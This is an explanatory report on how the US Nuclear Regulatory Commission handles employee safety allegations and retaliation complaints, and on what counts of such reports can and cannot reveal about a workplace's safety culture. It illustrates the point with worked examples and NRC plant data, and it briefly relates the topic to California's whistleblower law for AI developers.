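# Employee Safety Concerns as Oversight Indicators: The Nuclear Allegation Program and AI Developers

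## How nuclear workers raise safety concerns and what the NRC does with them

Workers at American nuclear power plants can report a safety problem to their employer or to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects the plants. The NRC logs the reports it receives, publishes yearly figures for each site, and may question a company when the figures for one of its plants rise. A rise is hard to interpret because the organisation may be getting worse, or its staff may be speaking more freely about existing problems.

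Dave Lochbaum, who wrote on nuclear safety for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, used two hypothetical plants to show why the number of reports is hard to interpret. In *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8* (Lochbaum, 2013), the NRC receives 20 reports about Plant X in one year and none about Plant Y. Workers at X may distrust their managers so much that they turn to the government. But Y could be the worse plant if its workers have such low standards that they report nothing to anybody. Lochbaum still thought the NRC's program was important because the agency looks into each report and so learns the context that the number alone lacks.

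### The basic terms

The NRC calls a report of this kind an *allegation*. Management Directive 8.8, *Management of Allegations* (2024), defines the term as an assertion of "impropriety or inadequacy associated with NRC-regulated activities" whose truth nobody has yet established. The term does not imply that the person is mistaken or acting in bad faith. The NRC accepts allegations regardless of how serious they are. An allegation may contain several concerns, typically between one and three, according to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024.

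*Safety culture*, the broadest term, refers to the values and behaviour through which leaders and staff put safety ahead of competing goals. One part of it is a *safety-conscious work environment*, where employees feel free to raise concerns with their managers and the NRC without fear of retaliation. The definition also requires the company to review concerns, give them the right priority, resolve them and promptly tell people the outcome.

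The NRC uses the term *chilling effect* when an event, decision or policy change gives people the impression that the company discourages or suppresses concerns. A single employee can have that impression. When it extends to several people, a shift crew or a whole department, the NRC calls the condition a *chilled work environment*, the opposite of a safety-conscious one. The NRC (2026) recently sent the nuclear company Holtec a formal "chilling effect letter" after finding a chilled work environment during an inspection.

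Lochbaum's Plant Y, which has no allegations, shows why it helps to distinguish safety culture from the narrower question of whether workers feel free to raise concerns. Its workers might keep quiet out of fear, which would make the work environment chilled. They might also see nothing worth reporting because nobody taught them to expect better, in which case the safety culture is poor even though no one is afraid. The lack of allegations could also mean that the plant runs well.

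### The routes open to a worker

Suppose a technician discovers that a colleague signed off a safety valve test without doing it. Workers normally start with their own management, so the technician tells a supervisor. Either of them can enter the problem in the plant's corrective action program, where the company logs faults, ranks them by safety significance and works to fix them. The NRC regards these programs as the main way to find and resolve problems. An entry becomes an allegation only if someone can explain why the company has mishandled it or will mishandle it. Allegation figures therefore leave out most of the problem reports at a plant.

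A technician who distrusts their supervisor can go to the employee concerns program, a company channel outside line management. The NRC reviews these programs when assessing how staff at a site feel about speaking up.

The nearest official outside the company is the resident inspector, an NRC employee who works at the plant. Workers can also call the NRC Safety Hotline or send allegations by email or letter. Any NRC employee may receive an allegation, and staff also find them in newspapers, broadcasts and social media. Lochbaum noted that some workers go to journalists or advocacy groups instead, to protect their identities and jobs.

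When an employee mentions a fault during a routine official conversation, the inspector treats it as an allegation only if the employee is dissatisfied with how the company handled it or if it involves wrongdoing, as the false signature would. Otherwise, the inspector treats it as ordinary business. The NRC also files as allegations some matters that no worker raised, mainly suspected wrongdoing that plant management reports or its own inspectors find. To learn about the work environment, the agency therefore looks at allegations from *onsite sources*: current and former employees and contractors, plus anonymous people, whom it assumes to belong to one of these groups.

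### What the NRC does with an allegation

The NRC does not accept information off the record. The staff member who takes a call asks for the caller's name and as much detail as possible, because the agency may have further questions and wants to report back. If the caller declines to give a name, the staff member mentions that the telephone number is visible and asks whether the NRC may call it in the rare event that public safety requires more information. The report should reach an allegation coordinator within five calendar days, and the coordinator gives it a number in a database that holds no names. If the report points to a possible immediate or significant threat, which the NRC calls an "overriding safety issue," managers can act before any further procedure.

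An Allegation Review Board normally meets within 30 days of the NRC receiving a concern. A senior manager chairs the board, which also includes the allegation coordinator and at least one other responsible official. An investigator and a lawyer should attend if the case involves wrongdoing or discrimination. The board judges the safety significance of each concern, decides who will look into it and sets a completion date. Within the same 30 days, if the NRC knows who the worker is, it should send them a letter restating the concerns so they can correct any misunderstanding.

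Only NRC staff who need a worker's name learn it. The agency will neither confirm nor deny to outsiders that a particular person made an allegation, and its inspection reports describe a problem without mentioning that a worker raised it. Staff must explain the limits of this protection at the start. An overriding safety issue, a court order, a freedom of information request or a wrongdoing investigation can force disclosure. In a retaliation case, the NRC always tells the employer the worker's name, because it cannot examine how a company treated someone without identifying that person. Workers can ask for a written confidentiality agreement, but the NRC grants these sparingly and does not offer them for retaliation complaints. Workers must therefore give up anonymity to complain of retaliation, so some of these complaints may never enter the record.

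The board then decides whether to send its own inspectors or reviewers, ask the company for information, or do both. The NRC's policy is to involve the company whenever possible and appropriate, because the company has the main responsibility for safety and ready access to the equipment, documents and people. The request leaves out the worker's name. The company should show in its answer that its reviewers were qualified and independent, and explain how it chose the people it interviewed and the samples it examined. NRC staff verify part of the answer themselves.

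The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, objected to this preference in 2009, when an earlier version of the directive told staff to refer "as many allegations as possible" to the company. POGO wanted "as few" instead. The objection has some force, because a worker may have gone to the NRC after the company did nothing. The present directive partly addresses this objection. Except in urgent cases, the board should generally not send the company a request that would expose the worker, compromise an investigation, or go to the managers under suspicion. The board also considers the worker's view and how well the company has answered past requests. A worker who distrusts management more generally still depends on the board's judgement.

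The false signature would go to the NRC's investigators as possible *wrongdoing*, which means a wilful violation of the rules, either deliberate or through careless disregard. Technical staff normally coordinate with the investigators before inspecting anything or approaching the company. If the investigators substantiate the claim, they inform the Department of Justice, which may prosecute. The investigators can also interview employees when nobody suspects a violation, for instance about the work environment.

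At the end, the NRC sends the worker a closure letter with its evaluation of each concern. Lochbaum gave 180 days as the agency's goal for resolving an allegation, and the 2024 directive uses the same interval for status letters in slow cases. A worker who finds the answer wrong or incomplete can write back. The board must then meet again, and the NRC should normally reply within 30 days.

A concern counted as unsubstantiated in the statistics may still be true. The worker may have the facts right, but the NRC may see no safety problem or violation in them. The board can also close a concern because it has too little information to decide. This seems a particular risk for anonymous reports, because nobody can contact the worker with questions.

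In 2026 the NRC reorganised the offices that do this work. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction* (2026), the Office of Enforcement, which ran the program, is no longer a separate office, and the Office of Investigations becomes a division. A new branch centrally supports the allegation work that remains in the NRC's regions and program offices. The NRC's *Volume 8*, its list of directives in this field, still shows the January 2024 procedure as active.

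### The ban on retaliation

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 forbids nuclear employers to discriminate against employees who raise safety concerns. *Nuclear Power Safety* (1997), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains that the NRC held it could investigate and penalise a company for retaliation but could not compensate the victim. In 1978 Congress therefore gave the Department of Labor the power to compensate victims, under section 210, now section 211. The NRC issued matching rules in 1982, including 10 CFR 50.7 for reactors.

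*Protected activities* under the law include telling the employer or the NRC about a suspected violation, refusing to take part in a practice after pointing out that it is illegal, and testifying before Congress or in official proceedings. Employees do not have to raise a concern with their managers first. Industry officials complained to GAO about a Labor Department ruling that protected workers who withheld a concern from the plant and took it straight to the NRC or the media.

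One act of retaliation can therefore set off two proceedings. The Department of Labor can order the company to reinstate the employee and pay lost wages, provided the employee files a written complaint within 180 days of the act. The NRC can cite or fine the company, and in the extreme case revoke its licence. Before it investigates, the review board asks whether the worker has made out a *prima facie* case, that is, one which supports a reasonable inference of discrimination at first sight. The worker must supply facts indicating that:

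- the worker engaged in a protected activity;
- the employer took an adverse action, such as dismissal, a demotion or a withheld pay rise;
- the people responsible for that action knew of the protected activity;
- the protected activity was at least part of the reason.

Of the discrimination concerns from reactor sites in 2024, 41% met this test, by the NRC's figures, against 39% the year before.

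Workers whose retaliation complaints pass the NRC's test are offered early mediation, in which a neutral mediator helps them and the employer look for a settlement. Both sides must agree to take part, and the 180-day limit for filing with the Department of Labor keeps running during mediation. If they settle, and NRC lawyers find no clause that would silence the worker, the agency doesn't investigate or take enforcement action. Eight of the offers for 2024 cases led to an agreement to mediate. Mediation spares both sides a long dispute, but it leaves no official finding on whether retaliation took place. There is also no finding when a worker withdraws a complaint. Among the 2024 cases that passed the test and had closed by April 2025, 83% ended because the worker dropped the complaint after an offer of mediation or investigation.

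People have long disputed how well the law protects workers who raise concerns. An NRC review team concluded in 1994 that the system at the time did not protect employees sufficiently. Industry officials told GAO that workers used complaints to avoid layoffs or poor appraisals, but had no data on how often this happened. NRC investigators closed 106 discrimination cases in fiscal year 1996 and found no discrimination in 96 of them. This is consistent with the industry's account, but it could also mean that an employer's motive is hard to prove.

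### The 1996 policy statement and the Reactor Oversight Process

Punishing an employer for retaliation does not by itself make other employees willing to speak up. In May 1996, the NRC set out its broader expectations in a policy statement on the freedom of nuclear employees to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. The statement addressed all employers under NRC authority, including contractors, and made the companies responsible for maintaining a safety-conscious work environment. The NRC accepts allegations that a plant's work environment is poor and considers them when assessing the plant, but it cannot cite the company for a violation on that ground alone because a policy statement is not a regulation.

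The NRC again relied on guidance in its *Proposed Generic Communication; Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2004). The draft suggested that companies track the number and trend of allegations, anonymous reports and internal concerns. One commenter objected that people go to the NRC for various reasons, some of them self-serving. NRC staff replied that the totals may still reflect the general work environment because they cover everyone who reports. But they conceded that no single indicator is enough, that no absolute number of concerns marks an unhealthy workplace, and that someone has to find out why the numbers changed.

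Allegations supplement the Reactor Oversight Process, the NRC's system since April 2000 for inspecting and rating operating reactors. The process covers reactor safety, radiation safety and security, and relies on at least two resident inspectors at every operating reactor, visiting specialists and numerical performance indicators. The NRC colour-codes inspection findings by safety significance and uses a table called the Action Matrix to match its response to a plant's record. The agency's allegation adviser provides data on allegation trends for each plant's periodic reviews. In 2026 the Commission cut safety inspection resources by about 38%, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The team inspection of how well a company finds and fixes its own problems now takes place every three years instead of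 two, uses two inspectors instead of four, and covers only the corrective action program. With fewer inspection hours, the NRC may depend more on what workers choose to report.

A California law, SB 53, protects certain employees of AI developers who report serious dangers and requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. It also requires the state's Attorney General to publish yearly summaries of whistleblower reports starting in 2027. Those reports will be comparable to the NRC's allegations, and readers will have to decide what it means when reports increase or when there are none.

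## What a count of safety concerns can and cannot measure

A safety problem leads to a report only if someone notices it and then decides to speak up. The number of reports to expect from a company therefore depends on three quantities:

*expected reports = problems present × share noticed × share of noticed problems that staff voice*

A fourth quantity, the share of voiced concerns that staff take outside the company, splits the total into internal and external reports. This simplified formula assumes that each problem produces at most one report, that no report is mistaken, and that nobody reports the same concern both inside and outside the company. Actual counts also vary by chance around the expected number, which matters most when the counts are small.

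Suppose Company A has 100 problems. Its staff notice half of them and raise 80% of those, which makes 40 reports. They take 5% of these reports outside the company. Company B has 200 problems and equally observant staff, but they raise only 30% of what they notice and take 20% of those reports outside.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems present | 100 | 200 |
| Problems staff notice | 50 | 100 |
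| Internal reports | 38 | 24 |
| External reports | 2 | 6 |
| All reports | 40 | 30 |
| Problems nobody reports | 60 | 170 |

Now imagine that B is company A a few years later. Its problems have doubled, but managers who look only at internal reports see those reports fall by more than a third and may think that safety has improved. The regulator sees external reports triple. Neither figure shows that unreported problems have risen from 60 to 170.

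The total doesn't help either, because Company B's 30 reports could equally come from a company with 75 problems whose staff are as observant and outspoken as A's. A fall from 40 reports to 30 could mean that a quarter of the problems have gone, or that the number of problems has doubled while most employees have stopped reporting them. A rise is just as ambiguous. If training helped A's staff notice 75% of problems instead of 50%, reports would rise from 40 to 60 without any new problems.

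### Why employees stay silent

Researchers who study organisations call what happened at Company B *silence*. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) defines *upward voice* as employees' voluntary communication of concerns, suggestions or information about problems to someone higher in the organisation, and *silence* as withholding such input. An employee who has noticed nothing is therefore not silent in this sense, though the count is the same in either case.

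Besides fearing retaliation, employees may stay silent because they don't know how to complain or doubt that complaining will achieve anything. Grittner and Johnson (2020), in *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations*, add that one person bears the risk of complaining, while everyone at the workplace benefits if conditions improve. Each employee may therefore wait for somebody else to complain. Promising anonymity doesn't necessarily help. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators’ Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, cite an earlier survey by Leonelli in which 59% of respondents believed that their identity would come out even if they reported anonymously.

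If fear keeps people quiet, reports should rise when speaking up becomes less risky. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested this by studying large increases in unemployment benefits, which reduce the financial loss from losing a job. After the increases, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator, and the regulator found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effect appeared mainly in firms where retaliation was more likely. At least some of the new complaints therefore seem to have been about real problems that employees had previously kept to themselves.

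Grittner and Johnson studied the opposite case, in which complaining became more dangerous. They used records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety. Complaints were generally more common where injuries had been more common the year before, so a complaint count carries some information about hazards. But as the share of Hispanic workers increased, injury rates rose and complaint rates fell.

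To test whether fear was the cause, they looked at Secure Communities, a program under which local agencies shared arrestees' fingerprints with immigration authorities. Counties joined at different times between 2008 and 2013, so they could compare places, industries and years. The program reduced complaints by at least 18% and increased injuries by at least 16% in an all-Hispanic workforce, relative to a workforce with no Hispanic workers. Most workplaces lie between these extremes, so the typical effect was smaller. The effect disappeared where workers were represented by a union, which could help them complain anonymously.

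Complaints alone would have suggested that these workplaces were getting safer. The workers feared deportation, which is different from fearing a hostile manager, but either fear can reduce the share of problems that people report. The study could reveal the underreporting because it also used data on serious injuries, which depended much less on workers' willingness to complain. Where serious accidents are rare, a regulator has no such measure to compare with the number of concerns.

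The injuries also point to a weakness in the formula, which treats the number of problems and employees' willingness to report them as independent. OSHA found more violations at the affected workplaces, and *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (Grittner and Johnson, 2021) concludes that employers most likely put less effort into safety because they expected fewer complaints. Employees' silence could likewise cause some of Company B's additional problems.

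### Comparing external with internal reports

Dividing external reports by internal ones removes much of the ambiguity. If *e* is the share of voiced concerns that staff report externally, the ratio is *e* ÷ (1 − *e*). The number of problems, the share noticed and the share voiced all cancel out, so the ratio depends only on whom employees tell once they have decided to speak. It is about 5% at Company A (2 ÷ 38) and 25% at Company B (6 ÷ 24).

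The NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) suggests that nuclear companies make a similar comparison, between the number of allegations made to the NRC and the number of concerns staff raise internally. The comparison may indicate whether employees are willing to raise concerns internally. Companies can also make it for retaliation complaints alone.

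However, because the number of problems cancels out, the ratio cannot show whether problems have increased. Reading a rising ratio as a sign of a worsening safety culture also assumes that employees who distrust their managers both raise fewer concerns and take a larger share of them outside. The example makes this assumption, which is plausible but not always true. Suppose Company C has 200 problems, as B does, and its employees stay silent as often as B's, but they take only 5% of the concerns they raise outside. C would expect 28.5 internal reports and 1.5 external ones, the same ratio as A. This could happen where employees fear the authorities as much as their employer, or do not know that an outside channel exists. A steady ratio is therefore weak evidence that all is well.

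The ratio can also change for reasons that have little to do with the company's safety culture, such as publicity. OSHA issued press releases about safety violations when the penalty exceeded a threshold, and Heese and Leonelli compared counties where it issued one with counties in the same state where the penalty was below it. In their preliminary results, covering 554 press releases between 2003 and 2023, tips about nearby facilities in the same industry rose by about 15%. The effect faded after about six months. It was strongest when the press release mentioned the whistleblower program or received news coverage.

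An increase of this size would raise Company A's external reports from 2 to 2.3, so it could not by itself explain a ratio like Company B's. The additional tips were also useful, since OSHA carried out more inspections and detected more violations. They revealed existing problems but did not show that the workplaces had become more dangerous.

A new company hotline lowers the ratio. If employees at Company B used one to report 16 of the 70 problems they had noticed but kept quiet about, internal reports would increase from 24 to 40 and the ratio would fall from 25% to 15%. That would be an improvement, even though the same number of concerns would reach the regulator. But the ratio would fall by the same amount if the 16 calls were about pay or personal disputes. Company data suggest that internal reports and reports to regulators can change independently. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive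 Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports no evidence that heavier use of internal systems is associated with more reports to regulators.

Reports that follow layoffs are harder to interpret. According to the NRC guidance, changes to employment conditions, including workforce reductions, put the most strain on a safety-conscious work environment. People who have lost their jobs can no longer use internal channels and have less to fear from the employer. Four external reports from laid-off staff would give Company A the same number as Company B, even if nothing had changed for the remaining employees. But a layoff can also frighten those employees into silence, so the increase should not be dismissed. Counting reports from current and former employees separately would help, except where the reports are anonymous.

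Comparing internal concerns with those raised to the regulator is also difficult in practice. The company knows how many concerns staff raise internally, and the regulator knows how many it receives. Someone has to combine the two sets of records, and both must count comparable things over the same period.

### Estimating the problems nobody reports

Researchers who study crime and fraud face a similar difficulty, because they see only the offences that somebody detects. They can estimate the total by dividing the number of detected offences by an estimate of the probability of detection. They can estimate that probability by examining some cases much more thoroughly than usual and counting the offences that were missed.

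The same method would work at Company B. Suppose independent reviewers check a random sample of its work and find 20 problems, of which staff had already reported 3. That suggests a reporting rate of 15%, so the company's 30 reports give an estimate of 200 problems in total (30 divided by 0.15). If confidential interviews then show that staff had noticed 10 of the 20, the reviewers can also conclude that employees notice half of all problems and report 30% of those they notice. In a similar sample of 20 problems at Company A, staff would have reported 8, or 40%, which gives an estimate of 100 problems in total.

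Real estimates would be less certain. With only 20 problems in the sample, one more or one fewer report would change the estimate considerably. Reviewers also miss problems, and they probably tend to find the same obvious ones that staff find. If so, the true reporting rate is lower than it appears, and the true number of problems is higher.

Inspectors' findings need a similar correction. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, used data from more than a thousand NRC inspections to estimate how often violations occurred, allowing for those that inspectors missed and those that persisted between inspections. He also studied how detection rates varied between inspectors. If one inspector regularly finds more violations than another at comparable plants, part of the difference between those plants' records comes from the inspectors.

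The NRC guidance includes a rougher check that needs no statistical model. A company can count how many of its most significant concerns its own staff identified, how many were discovered only when something went wrong, and how many an outside body found. If employees identified few of them, they are either missing problems or keeping quiet about them.

### What happens when a count carries penalties

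The example so far assumes that nobody is trying to influence the count, but managers have a reason to if a high number can cost the company money or cost them a bonus. Suppose Company A's managers have to bring the total down from 40 reports to 34. They could do this by fixing 15 of the 100 problems, or by fixing none and discouraging staff just enough to reduce the share voiced from 80% to 68%.

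Penalties can also encourage reports. An employee who expects to be laid off, or who is in a dispute over pay, gains bargaining power if one more report could hurt the company. GAO heard a similar claim from nuclear industry officials. Because suppression lowers the count and tactical reporting raises it, the total could stay stable even if both were common.

Economic theory suggests that responding more strongly to reports will not by itself solve the problem. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* models a regulator who relies on an employee to report a misbehaving manager. The manager threatens to retaliate if the regulator intervenes. If the regulator intervenes only after a report, the manager can infer from each intervention that the employee has probably talked, which makes the threat more effective. A regulator who responds too readily can therefore end up with no information.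 Also inspecting when nobody has complained gives employees some protection.

Severe penalties can also make reports less informative. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a boss who may abuse several employees. When the punishment is large, a boss who abuses one employee has a stronger reason to leave the others alone. The victim can infer that colleagues probably have nothing to report, and becomes reluctant to make an accusation that others are unlikely to support. Reports then become a poor guide to whether abuse took place, and abuse remains common. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) reaches a similar result for a system that combines accusations to decide whether someone committed at least one offence, without specifying which, and punishes severely if so.

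A penalty for exceeding a certain number of safety reports would also add accusations together. The comparison is limited because most safety problems are not deliberate, and nobody chooses how many employees will come across them. It fits retaliation and other intentional wrongdoing better. Still, one of Pei and Strulovici's proposed remedies, a smaller punishment, is relevant to any regulator considering consequences based on a count.

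The usual reply to these objections is that a regulator can limit its use of the count to deciding where to ask questions. In the NRC's *Allegation Program 2005 Annual Trends Report*, for example, staff reviewed five years of allegations and chose 15 reactor sites for closer review. Under such a system, a company can still face penalties for what the inquiry finds, but not for the count itself. Managers then gain less by suppressing reports. Employees also gain less by filing reports without substance, because somebody will examine them.

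This reduces the incentive to manipulate the count but does not remove it. A company still has reasons to prefer a low number, because an inquiry takes up managers' time, may bring bad publicity and can lead to penalties if it finds violations. A regulator could weaken those reasons by also asking questions when reports fall sharply or stop, since silencing employees would then attract attention too.

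## NRC allegation counts and what inspectors found at the plants they singled out

The NRC publishes yearly allegation counts and, for the few sites with unusually high numbers, reports whether it found a chilled work environment. Readers can therefore compare the counts with an independent review of the workplace.

### The national totals

From 2012 to 2016 the NRC received between 450 and 600 allegations a year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *TVA's Nuclear Allegators*. The number fell by about half between 2015 and 2019, according to Jarriel's *Allegation Program CY 2019 Annual Trends Report* (2020). The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2023* shows that it kept falling in 2020 and rose in 2021. "Materials" here covers fuel factories, hospitals and other users of radioactive material.

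| Year | Reactors | Materials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 153 | 50 | 203 |
| 2020 | 125 | 46 | 171 |
| 2021 | 164 | 73 | 237 |
| 2022 | 171 | 63 | 234 |
| 2023 | 182 | 88 | 270 |

A year later the NRC had revised the 2023 total to 268, and it counted 261 allegations for 2024.

Lisamarie Jarriel, then the NRC's allegation adviser, thought the closure of five reactor plants and the halting of one construction project explained only part of the fall in allegations up to 2019. She concluded that efforts by the NRC and the companies to make it easier to raise concerns had "most likely also contributed".

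The pandemic may also have reduced allegations in 2020, because it kept many employees and inspectors away from the plants. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2020* notes that 93% of reactor allegations came from onsite sources in both 2019 and 2020, and calls the data "not conclusive" on whether the pandemic had this effect. The comparison could hardly have settled the question, because when nearly all allegations come from workers, their share can stay at 93% even if the total halves.

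Staff also considered whether allegations had fallen because workers had lost confidence in the program. They checked how often people wrote back to complain about the NRC's answer, and such complaints remained rare. But this check misses workers who have given up on the NRC, because they don't send it allegations and so never receive an answer to complain about. Finally, staff suggested that most workplaces had become more supportive. The fall in allegations could also have reflected fear, but staff cited inspectors' observations as further evidence.

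According to the NRC's site figures, four sites together had 91 fewer onsite allegations in 2020 than in 2016: the Watts Bar and Sequoyah plants in Tennessee, the construction site for two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, and an abandoned construction project at Summer in South Carolina. Nationally, allegations fell by at least 250 over the same period. A national trend can therefore reflect local events, such as the end of a building project, as well as changes in the industry's culture.

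The increase in 2021 also had several causes. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Trends Report Shows Increase in Allegations* (2022), the NRC thought it reasonable to assume that employees' return to the plants had led to more allegations. If so, their absence probably reduced the number in 2020, though the agency could not establish this at the time. Of the 66 additional allegations in 2021, 27 concerned materials and 14 came from the Vogtle construction site, which leaves about 25 for all the other reactor sites together. Some of the materials allegations were about radioactive products for sale online, and followed a social media post by someone pleased with how the NRC had handled a concern.

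The NRC substantiated an average of about 22% of reactor concerns and 47% of materials concerns over the five years to 2024. The reactor figure ranged from 18% to 26% and was highest in 2023, when the NRC also received more reactor allegations than in any of the previous four years. This is some evidence that the increase in allegations did not consist mainly of unfounded complaints. Substantiation rates differed widely between types of concern. When the NRC published its reports on 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it had substantiated no discrimination concerns from the year covered, although many cases were still open.

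The content of the concerns can be more informative than the total. Concerns about a chilling effect rose by 39% in 2023, to 56, and fell by 40% in 2024. In 2023 workers most often blamed managers' behaviour, such as questioning employees about why they had written a problem report, or telling them to discuss a concern with management before writing one or talking to the NRC. Workers also complained of pressure to keep to schedules.

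### How the NRC chooses plants for review

A large plant can be expected to produce more allegations than a small one. The NRC therefore starts from the median number of onsite allegations per operating site, the number that separates the upper half of sites from the lower half. It multiplies the median by a factor that depends on the number of reactors or people at a site. Staff then take a closer look at the work environment of any site that exceeds the resulting limit. The median was 3 in 2023 and 2024, which gave these limits:

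| Type of site | Multiple of the median | Limit | Smallest count above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor, or fewer than 800 people | 2.25 | 6.75 | 7 |
| Two reactors, or 800 to 1,000 people | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Three reactors, or more than 1,000 people | 4.5 | 13.5 | 14 |

In 2020 and 2022 the median was only 2, but staff used 3 because comparing sites against such a low number would not have identified meaningful anomalies. With a median of 2, seven allegations would have been enough to single out a two-reactor plant. Using 3 kept the limits the same in all four years, so the rule worked much like a fixed threshold.

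If the median rose above 3, the limits would rise with it. If a change in the industry made workers everywhere more afraid of their managers and allegations doubled at every site, the median would double too, and no additional plant would stand out. The increase would appear only in the national total.

Staff use judgment in applying the rule. They allow for temporary increases in the number of people on site, such as when contractors arrive for a major project. In 2023 they reviewed Turkey Point, a two-reactor plant in Florida, although its nine allegations equaled the limit rather than exceeding it. They also examine five years of data for each site, while the limits only compare sites within a single year.

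### Saint Lucie and Quad Cities in 2024

Two plants exceeded the limits in 2024, according to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*. At Saint Lucie, a two-reactor plant in Florida, onsite allegations rose from 4 in 2023 to 20. Three quarters came from the company's own employees. The allegations included ten concerns about a chilling effect, six about discrimination and five about the corrective action program. Most related to the operations department, whose staff run the reactors.

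In June 2024 an NRC team completed a routine inspection of how well the plant found and fixed its problems. The team also interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection about the work environment. The interviewees felt free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation, although most were hesitant to take a nuclear safety concern to the employee concerns program.

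The NRC would have judged the plant healthy if it had relied on the 12 interviews, but none of the 12 interviewees worked in operations. A team led by a specialist in safety culture evaluated that department separately and interviewed about 75 people. It concluded that senior managers' behaviour had created a chilled work environment, and that most operators would not use their chain of command to raise nuclear safety concerns.

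The company's employee concerns program had also noticed more concerns from operations. But it had received no discrimination concerns, while the NRC had received significantly more of them than before. Employees who believed they had suffered retaliation apparently went only to the regulator. The NRC did not substantiate any of the six discrimination concerns, and a third of the people who had raised them chose not to pursue them. The NRC therefore confirmed that the department had a chilled work environment without finding that the company had retaliated against anyone, which is possible because managers can discourage people from speaking up without dismissing or demoting them.

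Inspectors returned in December 2024 and March 2025. On the second visit they spoke to 29 people, mainly from operations, and reviewed two independent assessments of the plant's safety culture. They identified no new problems.

At Quad Cities, a two-reactor plant in Illinois, onsite allegations increased from 3 to 11. They arrived steadily throughout the year, again mostly from the company's employees. More of them involved security than any other department. Only one, submitted anonymously, alleged a chilled work environment, and it was too vague to evaluate. Four alleged discrimination, and the NRC had not substantiated any of these when it published its report.

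In late 2024, inspectors interviewed 179 people at Quad Cities, some of them in focus groups. The interviewees came from operations, engineering, radiation protection, maintenance and security, and included first-line supervisors. The inspectors also spoke to the managers of these departments and of the employee concerns program. They judged the work environment adequate and found that workers were comfortable raising concerns.

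The two cases show the limits of comparing internal and external reports. At Quad Cities, the employee concerns program received more nuclear safety concerns than in the year before, so internal and external reports increased together. Both also increased in Saint Lucie's operations department, which had a chilled work environment. Saint Lucie differed in the subject of its allegations. Its 20 allegations included ten chilling effect concerns, which are concerns about fear. Those ten made up about 30% of the national figure and would have been hard to miss whatever the plant's total.

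The counts at both plants fell again in 2025. The June 2026 edition of the NRC's *Reactor Allegations from Onsite Sources by CY Received* shows two allegations for Saint Lucie and three for Quad Cities. The January edition had shown four for Quad Cities, so even a completed year's figure can change slightly. The tables do not include assessments of the work environment. The latest report on the NRC's *Allegations Annual Reports* page, last updated in July 2025, covers 2024.

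Two other plants had high counts in 2025. Columbia in Washington State and Palisades in Michigan, which have one reactor each, both had eight allegations in the June table. With a median of 3, both would exceed the limit for a single-reactor site unless the size of their workforces put them in a higher category.

### The plants flagged since 2020

The table below lists the sites that NRC staff singled out for their allegation counts from 2020 to 2024 and the agency's conclusion about each.

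| Year | Site | Onsite allegations | NRC's conclusion about the work environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Vogtle 3 and 4 (construction) | 24 | Healthy overall, but chilled in one contractor's department |
| 2021 | Vogtle 3 and 4 (construction) | 38 | Healthy |
| 2022 | Vogtle 3 and 4 | 28 | Most staff willing to raise concerns |
| 2022 | South Texas | 15 | Generally healthy, but security staff hesitant to approach some managers |
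| 2022 | Columbia | 11 | No sign of a weakening environment |
| 2023 | Columbia | 13 | Operations department chilled |
| 2023 | Watts Bar | 11 | Healthy |
| 2023 | River Bend | 10 | Contractor group chilled |
| 2023 | Turkey Point | 9 | Healthy |
| 2024 | Saint Lucie | 20 | Operations department chilled |
| 2024 | Quad Cities | 11 | Adequate |

The 2021 entry is based on the inference that Vogtle was the unnamed site that, according to Morgan Lewis, accounted for nearly 25% of reactor allegations and had a healthy environment. Vogtle's 38 allegations were 23% of that year's 164, and no other site had nearly as many. For 2022, the NRC reviewed Vogtle's two new reactors separately because one had received permission to load fuel. It listed 14 allegations for Unit 4, but these appear to overlap with the 28 that later reports give as the total for both units.

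For 2019, Jarriel mentioned reviews of two operating sites without naming them. They were probably Watts Bar, with 21 onsite allegations, and Browns Ferry in Alabama, with 19, because the median was 3 and no other operating site would have exceeded the limits. Both belong to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility. Utility Dive, a trade news site, reported that many of the allegations at the two plants concerned a chilled environment. Watts Bar was already under a chilling effect letter at the time.

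In four of the 11 cases in the table, the NRC or the company confirmed that at least one department or contractor group was chilled. Counting the hesitant security staff at South Texas would bring the total to five. The NRC did not conclude in any case that the whole site was chilled. A site's count can therefore rise because of one department, and a chilled department can go unnoticed in that count if several others are healthy.

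Vogtle accounts for three of the 11 cases, which was almost inevitable given its size. About 12,300 people had access to the construction site at the beginning of 2020 and 11,100 at the end. The NRC's highest category begins at just over 1,000 people, so Vogtle had the same limit of 13.5 allegations as a site with a tenth of its workforce. Its 24 allegations in 2020 were about two per thousand workers. A plant with 900 workers and the median number of allegations, three, has a higher rate of more than three per thousand.

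Adjusting for the workforce also changes the apparent trend at Vogtle. According to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2022*, allegations there fell 26% that year, from 38 to 28. But the number of workers fell by about 28% as construction of Unit 3 ended, so the rate per worker hardly changed. Of the eight cases other than Vogtle, three involved a confirmed chilled group, or four if South Texas is included.

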